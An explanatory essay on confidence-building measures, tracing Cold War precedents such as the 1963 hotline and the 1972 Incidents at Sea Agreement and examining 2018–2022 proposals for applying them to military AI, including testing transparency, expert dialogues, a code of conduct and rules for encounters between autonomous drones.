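# Confidence-building measures for military AI and the 2023 Political Declaration

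## What confidence-building measures are and what they did in the Cold War

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as sharing information or agreeing on rules of behaviour, that rival states take to lower the risk of a war neither intends. The United States and the Soviet Union developed the best-known examples during the Cold War, starting with a direct line between their capitals in 1963. Between about 2018 and 2022, analysts at American think tanks and universities proposed adapting the idea to military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). In February 2023 the US government published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which included only some of their proposals.

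A naval collision in 1967 illustrates the problem. On 10 May the American destroyer USS Walker was screening the aircraft carrier Hornet in the Sea of Japan while a Soviet destroyer kept trying to get closer to the carrier. Walker had orders to "shoulder" the Soviet ship, meaning to block its path with her own hull until it turned away. One observer counted fourteen approaches within 100 yards, two of them within fifty feet, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (2016). Shortly after eleven that morning, the two ships scraped along each other for about a minute. The next day Walker collided with another Soviet destroyer, which left both ships with holes above the waterline.

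Washington did not know whether anyone had ordered the collision. *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* (Streifer and Sabitov, 2020) lists the explanations that circulated at the time: a captain with general orders to harass the Americans had misjudged his distance, Moscow wanted a political incident over Vietnam, or the Soviets were retaliating for American planes buzzing their ships on the way to North Vietnam. The Soviet side professed no doubt. Admiral Gorshkov, who commanded the Soviet navy, argued that Walker must have meant to hit because her crew had already lowered the fenders. Walker's captain used similar reasoning about the second collision. The Soviet ship had flashed him a complaint about the rules of the road within two minutes, so he concluded that someone had written it beforehand. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, suggested guidance that would let captains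 use their weapons to protect their ships.

### Four types, and the border with arms control

Marie-France Desjardins, a sceptical analyst of the subject, sorted confidence-building measures into four types. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, adopts her list. With an example added to each, it runs:

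- information-sharing and communication, such as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow;
- inspections and observers, such as the aerial inspections that the two Cold War blocs accepted in the Stockholm Accord of 1986;
- "rules of the road" for military operations, such as the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972;
- limits on readiness and operations, such as the restraint on firearms along the disputed border between India and China.

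A confidence-building measure usually leaves arsenals unchanged and changes what each side knows about the other, or how their forces behave when they meet. Arms control, by contrast, is an agreement to forgo or limit weapons or their use. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, adds that confidence-building measures are non-binding and have no enforcement or verification.

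The distinction between confidence-building measures and arms control is not always clear. A rule against firing guns on a frontier limits the use of a weapon, so it could count as either. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was a formal accord with many provisions on what the parties "shall" do, which is hard to reconcile with the term "non-binding". When the White House (1963) announced the hotline, it called it a step forward in "arms control and disarmament".

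### The hotline

Both superpowers had proposed better communication before October 1962, but as part of much larger disarmament plans. The Cuban missile crisis made it urgent. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes an American paper from December 1962 that proposed reserving a direct link for military crises moving too fast for normal consultation. The two governments signed the hot line agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963.

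The hotline between Washington and Moscow carried text rather than speech. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so the Soviet Union gave the United States four sets of Russian-language teleprinter equipment and received four English-language sets in return. A radio circuit served as a backup in case the cable failed. Each side agreed to keep its end running continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. Later agreements added satellite circuits, which came into use in 1978, and facsimile machines in 1986.

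Nobody sent a substantive message on the hotline for four years. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the day, the first reached Washington at 7:59 on the morning of 5 June 1967, from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to President Johnson, a few hours after war broke out in the Middle East. FAS credits the hotline with preventing possible misunderstanding of American fleet movements in the Mediterranean during that war. A message of 8 June shows the kind of misunderstanding that was possible, though it went by ordinary telephone. Torpedoes had hit an American ship, the USS Liberty, off Port Said, and a State Department official rang the Soviet chargé d'affaires to tell him that eight aircraft were leaving a US carrier only to investigate, according to a record in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* collection. Without the call, Moscow might have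 had to guess why carrier aircraft were heading for the war zone.

A direct line between heads of government, though, could not help two captains whose ships were thirty-five feet apart. The governments responded to the Walker collisions with the usual protests and summoned diplomats, but the navies had no rules for the encounters themselves.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The United States proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet Union did not take up the proposal for more than two years. On 9 November 1970, a Soviet destroyer cut in front of the British carrier Ark Royal in the eastern Mediterranean to disrupt her flight operations. The carrier hit the destroyer and knocked seven Soviet sailors overboard, two of whom died. According to the Naval Historical Foundation, Moscow agreed the next day to hold talks. The timing does not prove that the collision prompted the decision,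 but the Soviet navy had just seen that such maneuvers could kill its own sailors.

The negotiators needed only two rounds of talks to reach the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Admiral Gorshkov, who had accused the captain of the USS Walker of malice, signed it for the Soviet side at the Moscow summit in May 1972.

Most of the agreement covers conduct that sailors can see. Raynova (2016) sets out its clauses in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*. Ships must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, throw objects towards them or light up their bridges. They must not hinder the other side's formations, or its ships while they are launching aircraft or taking on supplies. Ships may carry out surveillance, but only from a distance that avoids the risk of collision. Pilots must not perform aerobatics over the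 other side's ships. The agreement set no fixed safe distance and left a joint committee to consider whether fixed distances would work.

Ships also had to announce their operations and intentions, using signals from the ordinary collision rules and the International Code of Signals, or others that the two navies had agreed. A carrier signalled before launching or landing aircraft, and a ship gave warning if submarines were exercising nearby. The navies also drew up short codes for particular activities, such as "IR 1" for oceanographic work. Each side usually broadcast a warning three to five days before it did anything likely to endanger shipping or aircraft.

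If an incident still occurred, the two navies exchanged information through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and delegations met every year to review the record. The consultative committee's first meeting led to a 1973 protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

Pedrozo (2012) holds that for forty years the agreement "all but eliminated" unsafe ship handling and aerobatics when the two forces operated close together, including in 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships deployed to the eastern Mediterranean. A US Navy instruction quoted by FAS credits the agreement with having "greatly reduced friction". According to FAS's history of the accord, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. These are mostly the US Navy's verdicts on its own agreement, and relations between the superpowers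 were improving anyway in the 1970s, which could account for some of the drop. But Lehman was already saying in 1983 that relations at sea were getting better, while East-West relations as a whole were getting steadily worse. That is the best reason to think the rules themselves contributed to the improvement.

The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* reports that twelve NATO members eventually signed agreements of this sort with Moscow. Close passes continued. In June 2016 an American destroyer shouldered a Russian frigate away from a carrier in the eastern Mediterranean, and each side blamed the other, much as in 1967. The yearly review still outlived the Soviet Union, and the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) reports a session that May.

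### Helsinki and after

On land, the worry was that a large exercise near a border could look to the other side like the start of an attack. The Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, a forum of thirty-five states from both blocs and the neutrals, addressed this in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which formalised the idea of confidence-building measures. States would announce exercises in advance and let foreign observers watch. The aim was to convey "credible evidence of the absence of feared threats", a phrase that *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building* (Fisher, 1998) quotes from earlier writers.

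Fisher calls the Helsinki measures mostly voluntary and of minor military significance. The Stockholm Accord of 1986 and the Vienna agreement of 1990 were stronger, with provisions for observation and access that made notices easier to check. Under the Vienna Document, a state worried by another's unusual troop movements may also ask for an explanation, which the other must give within 48 hours. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the first state may request a meeting within a further 48 hours.

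How much these measures contributed to peace in Europe is disputed. SIPRI's *Confidence- and Security-building Measures in the New Europe* (2004) credits them with a "real part" in easing tension. *The challenges and contradictions in European confidence- and security-building* (2024) finds little indication that they gave either side confidence in the other's benign intent, and military exercises remained a point of conflict. Fisher does not decide whether the measures changed perceptions, helped along a change already under way, or hardly mattered. Desjardins, in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, thought the idea was oversold, since such measures take as much painstaking negotiation as other solutions. The narrower claim that the measures made accidents and misreadings less likely does not require the two sides to have come to trust each other, and the naval record supports it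 better than the European record does.

### The record outside Europe

India and China signed border agreements, including those of 1996 and 2005, to stop incidents from escalating where they dispute the frontier. The agreements did not prevent their troops from fighting in 2020 along the Line of Actual Control, the de facto border in the Himalayas. CNAS argues that they probably kept the death toll down, because both sides generally left their firearms unused, as they had agreed. This can't be confirmed, since no one knows how the fighting would have gone without the agreements.

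Confidence-building measures have achieved less elsewhere. India and Pakistan have a hotline. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations, a bloc that works by consensus, has struggled to turn its talks on the South China Sea into policy on contested issues. In cyberspace, governments could not agree on basic definitions, and some did not want limits on their activities.

CNAS concludes from this that confidence-building measures need a shared interest to work. Washington and Moscow were enemies, but neither wanted a nuclear war to start because a destroyer captain misjudged his turn. The major powers have no such clear common interest in cyberspace. Fisher adds that the two blocs in Europe had largely accepted the postwar borders before they signed at Helsinki. India and China had not settled theirs, and their confidence-building measures reduced gunfire but did not prevent fighting.

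### What changes with software

Analysts writing about military AI around 2020 mostly meant machine learning, software that learns patterns from data. The uses they had in mind ranged from sorting recruits to surveillance, early warning and battlefield weapons. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, stressed in a paper on AI safety and the great powers that machine learning is a set of techniques that enable military capabilities, and that the techniques are not weapons in themselves. That makes machine learning an awkward subject for rules modelled on those for ships.

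Some of the uses bring back the Walker problem in a worse form. An autonomous system, once activated, selects and carries out actions without further human input. If one fires on a foreign patrol, the other government has to work out whether leaders ordered the attack, the machine malfunctioned, or it followed its programming in a situation no commander had foreseen. That last possibility hardly arises with a human captain, who can follow an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". CNAS judged that the most advanced AI systems of the time could not follow such an instruction. If the machine has lost its communication link, its own side may also be unable to call it back.

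Military AI is also harder to observe than ships or missiles. A lookout can see a torpedo tube swing round, and a satellite can photograph a missile silo. But two drones from the same factory look identical even if only one waits for a human to approve each shot, and a software update can remove that requirement overnight. CNAS expected the shift of military capability into software to make it harder for governments to judge each other's strength, although it acknowledged that AI used for intelligence might make armies easier to assess.

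The Cold War provision closest to a software clause is in the 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities, which Raynova also summarises. It applied only if one side noticed interference with its command and control networks. That side could then notify the other, which had to stop the interference if it found that its own forces were the cause.

Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that the Cold War measures were unlikely to succeed unless adapted to current conditions. They argue that it is hard for states to be certain how a new technology changes the unwritten rules of war until they have fought with it. Talking beforehand may be a way to learn some of this without fighting.

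## Proposals for openness, testing and shared rules, 2018 to 2022

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made an early case, based on American self-interest, for working with rivals on the safety of military technology. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (May 2018), he argued that a technological lead may deter attacks but does nothing to prevent accidents. New technologies also spread, often to countries that spend less on safety, and an accident abroad could affect the United States. He therefore wanted Washington to help its opponents keep control of their own systems, through measures ranging from agreed reporting systems to treaties.

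CSET's *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (Imbrie and Kania, 2019) turned this kind of advice into measures for AI that the United States, China and Russia might adopt. The next month, Imbrie and Kania put the steps in order in CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*. Governments would first agree on definitions. Joint reviews of safety research, unofficial talks and shared testing methods would follow, and talks between the militaries would come later. Horowitz and colleagues' article on adapting the Cold War measures appeared in the journal *Orbis* in September 2020.

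Horowitz and Scharre published the longest list of measures in their CNAS report of 12 January 2021, after workshops in 2019 and 2020. They called the measures "preliminary concepts" for research and discussion, described their benefits and drawbacks, and said they were not advocating any particular option. On the same day, Horowitz and Kahn (2021) addressed the incoming administration more directly in *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI*, arguing that it could seek cooperation on military AI and still pursue American military leadership.

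These authors were a small, connected group. Helen Toner, then director of strategy at CSET, reviewed the CNAS report. On 5 March 2021 she joined Horowitz and Kerstin Vignard, of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, on a panel that Scharre moderated, which CNAS published as *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021). That week the National Security Commission on AI, a body appointed by Congress, released its final report, which recommended several of the same measures. Horowitz and Scharre had both been consultants to the commission, so the overlap between the lists is weaker evidence of a broad consensus than it looks.

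### The race to skip tests

Scharre did not think the great powers were in an AI arms race, and he worried more about haste. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he used a 1979 definition of an arms race, under which military spending grows by more than 10 per cent a year, compared with the usual 4 or 5 per cent. Bloomberg Government had estimated the Pentagon's spending on AI research at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of its budget.

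Militaries test and evaluate a system before and after fielding it to check that it works as intended, and this takes time. Horowitz and Scharre feared that a military that expected its rival to field a new system early would cut its own tests short to keep up. The rival, expecting the same, would cut its tests too, so both expectations would come true and both militaries would have systems more likely to fail. Horowitz and Scharre call this a "race to the bottom" on safety, and it can happen even if neither government wants unreliable weapons.

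Militaries might not behave like this, because commanders want equipment that works, and military specifications often demand more robustness than commercial ones. But armed forces also tolerate accidents. Scharre counts more than 5,000 US service members who died in accidents outside war between 2006 and 2020. His example of skipped tests is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard called vortex ring state, which caused a crash that killed 19 service members in April 2000.

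The V-22's programme manager blamed a funding deadline. The case therefore shows that a military will cut tests when it is in a hurry, but the hurry had nothing to do with a rival. Horowitz and Scharre give examples that do involve rivals, though the parallels are looser. They suggest that competition may have sped up the introduction of poison gas in the First World War, and they point to Boeing's rush to beat Airbus with the 737 Max.

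Whether openness can stop such a race depends on why each side cuts back on testing. The table ranks the four outcomes for one side, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), under two motives.

| Outcome | It only fears falling behind | It wants a lead |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides test fully | 4 | 3 |
| It cuts tests, the rival does not | 3 | 4 |
| Both sides cut tests | 2 | 2 |
| It tests fully, the rival does not | 1 | 1 |

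A military that only fears falling behind does best by copying its rival, so learning that the rival is testing properly can end the race. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A military that wants a lead is in a prisoner's dilemma, because it does better by cutting tests whatever the rival does. It would treat evidence of a rival's caution as a chance to get ahead, and only an enforceable limit would stop it. Horowitz and Scharre's account of a self-fulfilling prophecy assumes that militaries only fear falling behind.

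*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) partly supports that assumption. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and their choices depended on what their opponent had just done, as they would in an assurance game. But participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. If defence ministries behave the same way, which the experiment can't establish, openness that reveals who is behind could make that side less careful.

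### Openness about testing

The easiest proposal to carry out was for national leaders to say publicly that military AI needs rigorous testing. Horowitz and Scharre expected this to help partly at home, since officials who want more testing could cite the statement in arguments with colleagues. Other governments might also follow. They thought such statements would carry more weight alongside large investments in testing. They argued that developers find faults through experiments and tests, in response to the possible objection that too much emphasis on testing would discourage experiments. They accepted, however, that delay does more harm in wartime.

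A government can also praise testing in public and skip it in private. Horowitz and Scharre argued that this does not harm countries that do what they say. But it does harm an honest country that slows its own schedule because it believed its rival, and the measure is supposed to end the race by getting countries to trust each other enough to slow down.

Toner wanted the statements to say more. At the CNAS panel she called it an "open secret" that the machine learning of the day was good at labelling photos but terrible wherever the outcome really mattered. She asked why the United States did not tell Russia and China that everyone could see these systems weren't ready. Horowitz replied that the Pentagon understood the limits better than outsiders thought, and that the best evidence was what it had chosen not to deploy. Scharre thought senior leaders were mostly telling people to go faster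 and sort out testing later. Foreign governments can hear those speeches more easily than they can detect a decision not to deploy a system.

A government could go further and publish its testing procedures without revealing what a particular system can do. Horowitz and Scharre compare this with how the United States handles legal reviews of new weapons. It urges other countries to carry out strict reviews but keeps its own reviews of specific weapons private. They think the United States would accept publishing procedures more readily than intrusive measures, and that countries wanting to learn from the American military might join in.

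Vignard also cited Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, as a precedent. The United States drew a lot of criticism abroad for being the first to publish such a policy, but she considered its publication an important act of transparency. A country that discloses first gives its critics something to quote, a drawback the CNAS list leaves out. Foreign readers also can't tell from published procedures whether anyone followed them.

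Common international standards for testing would let governments judge each other's claims by the same measure. Gupta's *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)* (2020), which summarizes a paper by Imbrie and Kania, points out that countries may weigh false alarms and missed targets differently. A system tuned never to miss a tank will mistake more tractors for tanks, so two militaries that had both promised to "test rigorously" could run the same test on it and disagree about whether it passed.

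Horowitz and Scharre accepted that nobody could enforce or verify such standards but hoped that like-minded states would support them anyway. A more basic problem was that nobody knew what the standards should contain. Toner said it was unclear how to test machine-learning systems, and Scharre cited a 2017 report in which JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, doubted that the usual methods of verifying software would work on neural networks.

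The last of the testing proposals was joint research on AI safety by civilian scientists. It would place no obligations on armed forces, and Horowitz and Scharre compare it to the Apollo-Soyuz mission of 1975, in which American and Soviet crews cooperated in space. Subjects suggested in CSET's article include standards for checking self-driving vehicles and failsafe mechanisms. The drawback is that the research could also have military uses. For example, a method that keeps a delivery vehicle working in fog may do the same for an armed vehicle.

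### Does it help to make a rival's weapons safer?

All the testing proposals face the same objection, which Imbrie and Kania raised in 2019. Better testing would make a rival's AI systems more reliable, so the rival could deploy them faster and fight better with them. Horowitz and Scharre agreed that this was the main drawback. They left each country to judge whether a rival's unsafe systems or its effective ones were the greater danger.

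The comparison is one of expected losses. Suppose that a rival's poorly tested system has a yearly chance *p* of causing a dangerous accident, and that better testing would cut the chance to *q*. Let *A* be the harm that such an accident would do to your country. Let *w* be the yearly chance of a war with the rival, and *B* the extra harm that its better weapons would do to you in that war. Helping the rival test is worthwhile if

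(*p* − *q*) × *A* > *w* × *B*

In an invented example, testing cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and an accident would do you 100 units of harm. Help with testing then reduces your expected harm by 1 unit a year. If the yearly chance of war is 1 per cent and the rival's improved weapons would do 50 units of extra harm in a war, help adds half a unit of expected harm, so it is worth giving. If the chance of war is 3 per cent, help adds 1.5 units and is not worth giving. If an accident could start the war, *A* must also include the harm from the war.

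Imbrie and Kania left open how much each country cares about reliability before it fields a weapon, which could affect whether helping it with testing reduces danger. Such help makes accidents less likely if a military would deploy an unreliable system anyway, but a military that would have waited until the system worked can use the help to deploy sooner.

Horowitz and Scharre replied that a country could limit the damage by sharing only high-level information about its testing bureaucracy and withholding technical details that would improve a rival's tests. That makes *B* smaller, but it also shrinks the gap between *p* and *q*, because foreign engineers would learn very little about finding faults from an outline of the Pentagon's approval process. The outline can still affect the rival's motives. A rival that believes the Americans are testing properly has less reason to skip its own tests,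 which it can run with methods it already has. Its weapons would still work better, though they would arrive later. The reply therefore addresses the leak of technical knowledge better than the objection as a whole, and it works only if the rival believes what it reads.

Later analysts made a similar distinction. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) judges that talks on non-technical subjects, such as frameworks for managing risk or how to run a safety institute, are less likely to speed up Chinese AI, though some could have the same "seatbelt-and-brakes" problem. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) assesses proposed areas of joint technical research against four risks of working with a rival.

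Both Toner and the CSET article cited a Cold War precedent for helping a rival with safety. The United States developed permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Toner recalled that it "just handed that to the Soviets", while the article says, more cautiously, that it offered to share them. The comparison with AI is imperfect because research that makes an AI system more reliable usually improves the weapon itself, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more accurate.

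### Unofficial and military talks

Track II dialogues are talks between experts from rival countries who do not speak for their governments. Track 1.5 dialogues include both such experts and officials. Because Track II participants cannot commit their governments, both the risk and the potential gain are low. Horowitz and Scharre saw two main uses for Track II talks: experts can try out ideas that officials could not safely raise, and some may later enter government and bring the lessons with them.

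These talks were already under way. Sisson writes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened a US-China dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Scharre had also spent almost two years in talks with Chinese military experts by the time of the CNAS panel. He found them much like their American counterparts, aware of the technology's limits and wary of a binding agreement that might restrict them. Legal and ethical questions came up less, but the Chinese experts were deeply concerned about keeping humans in control. He thought authoritarian leaders have their own reasons to want this, since they control their armed forces tightly.

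It is hard to judge how reliable such impressions are. Toner pointed out that Chinese participants at international events often worry more than Americans do about speaking out of turn. She learned more from a mostly Chinese-language conference at a military university in Changsha in 2018, where two or three of the many presentations dealt with AI and international stability. According to CSET's article, no single US government office seemed to keep track of these dialogues, so experts could make progress without anyone able to act on it hearing about it.

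Direct talks between militaries would let each side question people who command the other's forces. If one side planned to send an autonomous vehicle into disputed waters, the other could ask beforehand how it would behave. Horowitz and Scharre preferred private talks to public statements because officers can discuss details back and forth and have less need to look tough for an audience at home. Misleading statements matter more in these talks than in Track II, where participants do not speak for their governments. The larger difficulty is that such talks are hardest to hold when trust is low, which is when they are most needed. Imbrie and Kania suggested adding AI to existing talks on nuclear and cyber issues. The National Security Commission on AI recommended discussing AI in the existing dialogue with Russia and setting up a similar dialogue with China.

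### A code of conduct

Vignard told the CNAS panel that the chances of binding UN rules were slim. The UN's discussions on autonomous weapons had a mandate for 25 days of meetings in 2020 and 2021, but after the pandemic began, states held only one five-day session, and some refused to attend because it was partly online. Horowitz doubted formal arms control for a more general reason. He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, which was never subject to arms control.

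Horowitz and Scharre suggested a written code of conduct, which need not be legally binding. It could set out general principles for the safe and responsible use of military AI, or more specific measures such as human control over nuclear launches or rules for encounters between autonomous systems. Its benefit would be to show each government what the others had publicly accepted. Ideally, all the major military powers would join. If they did not, a statement by like-minded countries could still make their own conduct clearer, but it would do less to stop countries from rushing testing to keep up with rivals, because the rivals they feared would not have joined.

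Horowitz and Scharre saw several drawbacks to a code of conduct. A vague code might satisfy governments and reduce momentum for more specific measures. Talks on a detailed code might collapse, or prompt countries to start rival negotiations in forums that suited them better, as had arguably happened with cyberspace. A country that held back a military capability because it trusted its rivals to follow the code would be exposed if they cheated. Horowitz and Scharre thought democracies ran more of this risk, partly because their bureaucracies often have rigorous procedures for complying with agreements. They expected these incentives to favour a looser code that would not restrain capabilities.

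Governments can also adopt a looser code before they have a way to check compliance. Vignard warned that governments that insisted on verification first would "be waiting for years". Horowitz thought the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of a verification system had probably made violations more likely, but he still valued the norm against biological weapons that the convention had helped to create.

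## Proposals for handling incidents between autonomous systems

Horowitz and Scharre gave more space to handling encounters between autonomous systems than to any other measure on their 2021 list. Drones were already causing disputes by then. China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016, and Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance aircraft in June 2019. People made the decisions in both cases. A dispute is harder to settle when the drone itself opens fire or strays over a border and the other side has to guess why.

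### Why a drone is harder to read than a captain

Armed forces have very little data for training machine-learning systems on the situations that matter most, such as the first minutes of a crisis. These systems can be brittle, meaning that they do well in the laboratory but fail badly when conditions change. CNAS gives the example of self-driving cars, which may be safer than human drivers in some settings but deadly in others that a person would handle easily.

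Software can cause an incident even when it works as designed, especially when two machines react to each other. Horowitz and Scharre cite a 2011 case in which booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon kept responding to each other until a book about flies cost $23,698,655.93. The programs were following their instructions, but no bookseller wanted that price. Armed drones that respond to each other's movements could escalate a confrontation in a similar way.

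Militaries want autonomy partly so that a craft can keep operating after it loses contact with its controllers. In a war between the United States and China, each side would probably try to cut the other's communications, so a craft could be out of reach just when leaders wanted to call it back. In the War of 1812, British and American troops likewise fought the Battle of New Orleans after negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not reached them.

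After the Walker collisions in 1967, there was doubt about whether they had been ordered. Each government could at least study what the other side's captain had done and signalled, and each navy could question its own captain. The doubt is worse with an autonomous boat, because its owner may need days to find out why it fired, and until then even an honest government can't give a full explanation.

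In *Autonomy and International Stability* (CNAS, 2024), a study of uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific, Tom Shugart concedes that few major wars have begun with an accident at sea or in the air. But he thinks the danger between the United States and China may be greater than that record suggests, because missile warfare at sea rewards whoever fires first. A smaller fleet that fires a surprise salvo can become the larger one within minutes. Governments that believe this have little time to investigate a strange incident.

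### An incidents agreement for machines

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and meant mainly for craft in the air and at sea. It would set rules for how autonomous craft behave when they meet foreign forces. Governments would tell each other about planned deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries would consult when questions came up, possibly over a hotline during an incident. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, but they wanted it in writing so that everyone would know what to expect.

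At the CNAS panel in March 2021, Kerstin Vignard suggested that some maritime systems would be good candidates in the short term for automated tripwires, which are built-in limits that stop a system from escalating by itself. The National Security Commission on AI had recommended such tripwires and mentioned them in connection with nuclear weapons.

The main argument for an incidents agreement is that foreign observers could check compliance by watching a drone's conduct, even though they can't see its software. A ship's crew can measure how close a drone came and record whether it pointed a weapon at them. Horowitz and Scharre add that this depends on how the rules are written. Observers could check whether a drone stayed 500 yards away, but not whether a human was in control.

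A drone's record of following the rules is weaker evidence of its future behavior than a captain's record is. Brittle software fails in situations that are new to it, so a hundred correct encounters are a poor guide to the first unusual one. Observation can show that a drone has broken a rule, which is useful for complaints and annual reviews, but it is much less useful for predicting what the drone will do in a crisis.

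Horowitz and Scharre cite maritime prize law as a precedent for how governments can regulate distant forces that act on their own. It began in the twelfth century, and European states developed it between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries. Warships and privateers (private ships that a government licensed to seize enemy vessels) spent long periods out of contact with home. Prize law set out which ships they could attack, how ships had to identify themselves, how much force was allowed, and what happened to the cargo and crew. Captains had a reason to comply because they normally needed a court to rule a seizure lawful before they could profit from it.

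Horowitz and Scharre wanted rules that enforce themselves, so that a state that breaks them hurts itself. In their examples from land warfare, an army that kills prisoners teaches its enemy to fight to the death, and soldiers who pretend to surrender teach the enemy to ignore white flags.

Prize law stopped working when it became dangerous to follow. First World War submarines were very good at sinking ships, but they could follow the rules only by surfacing, where they were easy to attack. Governments had tried to regulate submarines early in the century, but the rules did not adapt and the advantage of breaking them was too great, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. Any rule for autonomous craft raises the same question of how much obeying it would disadvantage a military in a war.

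### Markings, closed areas and shooting second

One proposal was to mark autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or radio signals to show others their level of autonomy. Pilots similarly tip a wing to show the missiles underneath, but they can't show missiles they don't have, whereas a military can put a false marking on a drone. It might label a remotely piloted boat "autonomous" to make others keep their distance, or label an autonomous one "human-controlled" so that nobody treats it as a hazard. Horowitz and Scharre concluded that markings would work only if states had strong reasons to use them truthfully.

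Markings that honestly show a system's level of autonomy could still mislead. Horowitz and Scharre thought that a signal people trusted but misunderstood could be worse than no signal. Helen Toner pointed out to them that "levels of autonomy" are unclear, especially in a system that switches between modes. Operators have misread even their own automated systems, which may have contributed to a US Army Patriot battery shooting down a US Navy F-18 in 2003. A foreign crew that saw only a signal light would know far less about the system than those operators did about theirs.

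Shugart also recommends standard signals, including a way to show that a military has lost control of a craft. The international collision regulations already require something similar of ships, as a vessel that cannot manoeuvre must show two red lights, one above the other, at night. A loss-of-control signal would warn other vessels, but a military could also misuse it by sending a drone close to a foreign ship with the signal on and blaming a fault.

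States could also agree to keep autonomous systems out of certain places, such as demilitarised zones or airline routes. Shugart limits the idea to armed uncrewed systems. Incidents would usually be most dangerous in areas that two countries both claim, but there a promise to stay away can look like giving up the claim. China regards much of the South China Sea and the Taiwan Strait as its own, while the US Navy sails there to show that it does not accept this. Horowitz and Scharre therefore expected closed areas to work best where both sides already admit that a dispute exists and have ways of keeping their forces apart. Even there, a state could send a drone to look inside the area and call the intrusion a navigation error.

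A country could unilaterally announce how its autonomous systems will behave. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a country declaring that its autonomous ship will fire back if fired upon. If every country declared this and programmed its craft never to fire first, all of them would be safer. They compare this to announcing that you will drive on the right and suggesting that others do the same. The comparison holds only when both sides mainly want to avoid a crash.

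The "shoot second" promise is easy to keep in peacetime but harder to keep when war looks likely, because firing first gives an advantage. The rival knows this and may not wait to find out whether the promise holds. The promise also doesn't prevent harassment short of gunfire. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft interfered with an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea and collided with it, and the drone crashed although nobody had fired. The craft must also recognise an attack correctly. If one drone mistakes a flare for a missile, it will fire in response, and the drone on the other side, following the same policy, will then shoot back at a real attack.

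### How much a message is worth

After an incident, the government that owns the system will probably deny ordering it. The denial's value as evidence depends on how often a guilty government would also deny responsibility. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

Suppose one country's autonomous vessel fires on another's patrol boat. Before hearing anything, the victim's government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that someone ordered the attack and an 80 per cent chance that it was an accident. Let *a* be the chance that the owner would respond in a given way if it had ordered the attack, and *b* the chance that it would do so after an accident. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the attack was ordered, given that response, is

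0.2*a* / (0.2*a* + 0.8*b*)

A bare denial is weak evidence because a government would almost certainly issue one whether or not it had ordered the attack. If a guilty government would issue one 90 per cent of the time and an innocent one 95 per cent, a denial lowers a 20 per cent probability of guilt only to about 19 per cent (0.18 / (0.18 + 0.76)). If the owner instead recalls its other vessels from the area and shares the data on the fault, that is stronger evidence of innocence. A government that had ordered the attack would rarely do this, because it would lose its position and have to forge technical records well enough to fool foreign engineers.

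| The owner's response | Chance if ordered | Chance if accidental | Victim's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a bare denial | 90% | 95% | about 19% |
| Recalls its vessels and shares fault data | 5% | 70% | about 2% |
| Does not recall its vessels and share data | 95% | 30% | about 44% |

The last row follows from the second. If innocent governments usually recall their vessels and share data, a failure to do so is suspicious, and the estimate more than doubles. That is unfair to the 30 per cent of innocent governments here that have lost contact with their vessels or don't want to reveal how they work.

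The starting estimate also matters. A government that was at first 80 per cent sure that an order had been given would still put the chance at about 22 per cent after a recall and shared data, which may be too high to reassure it if its admirals are urging it to fire first.

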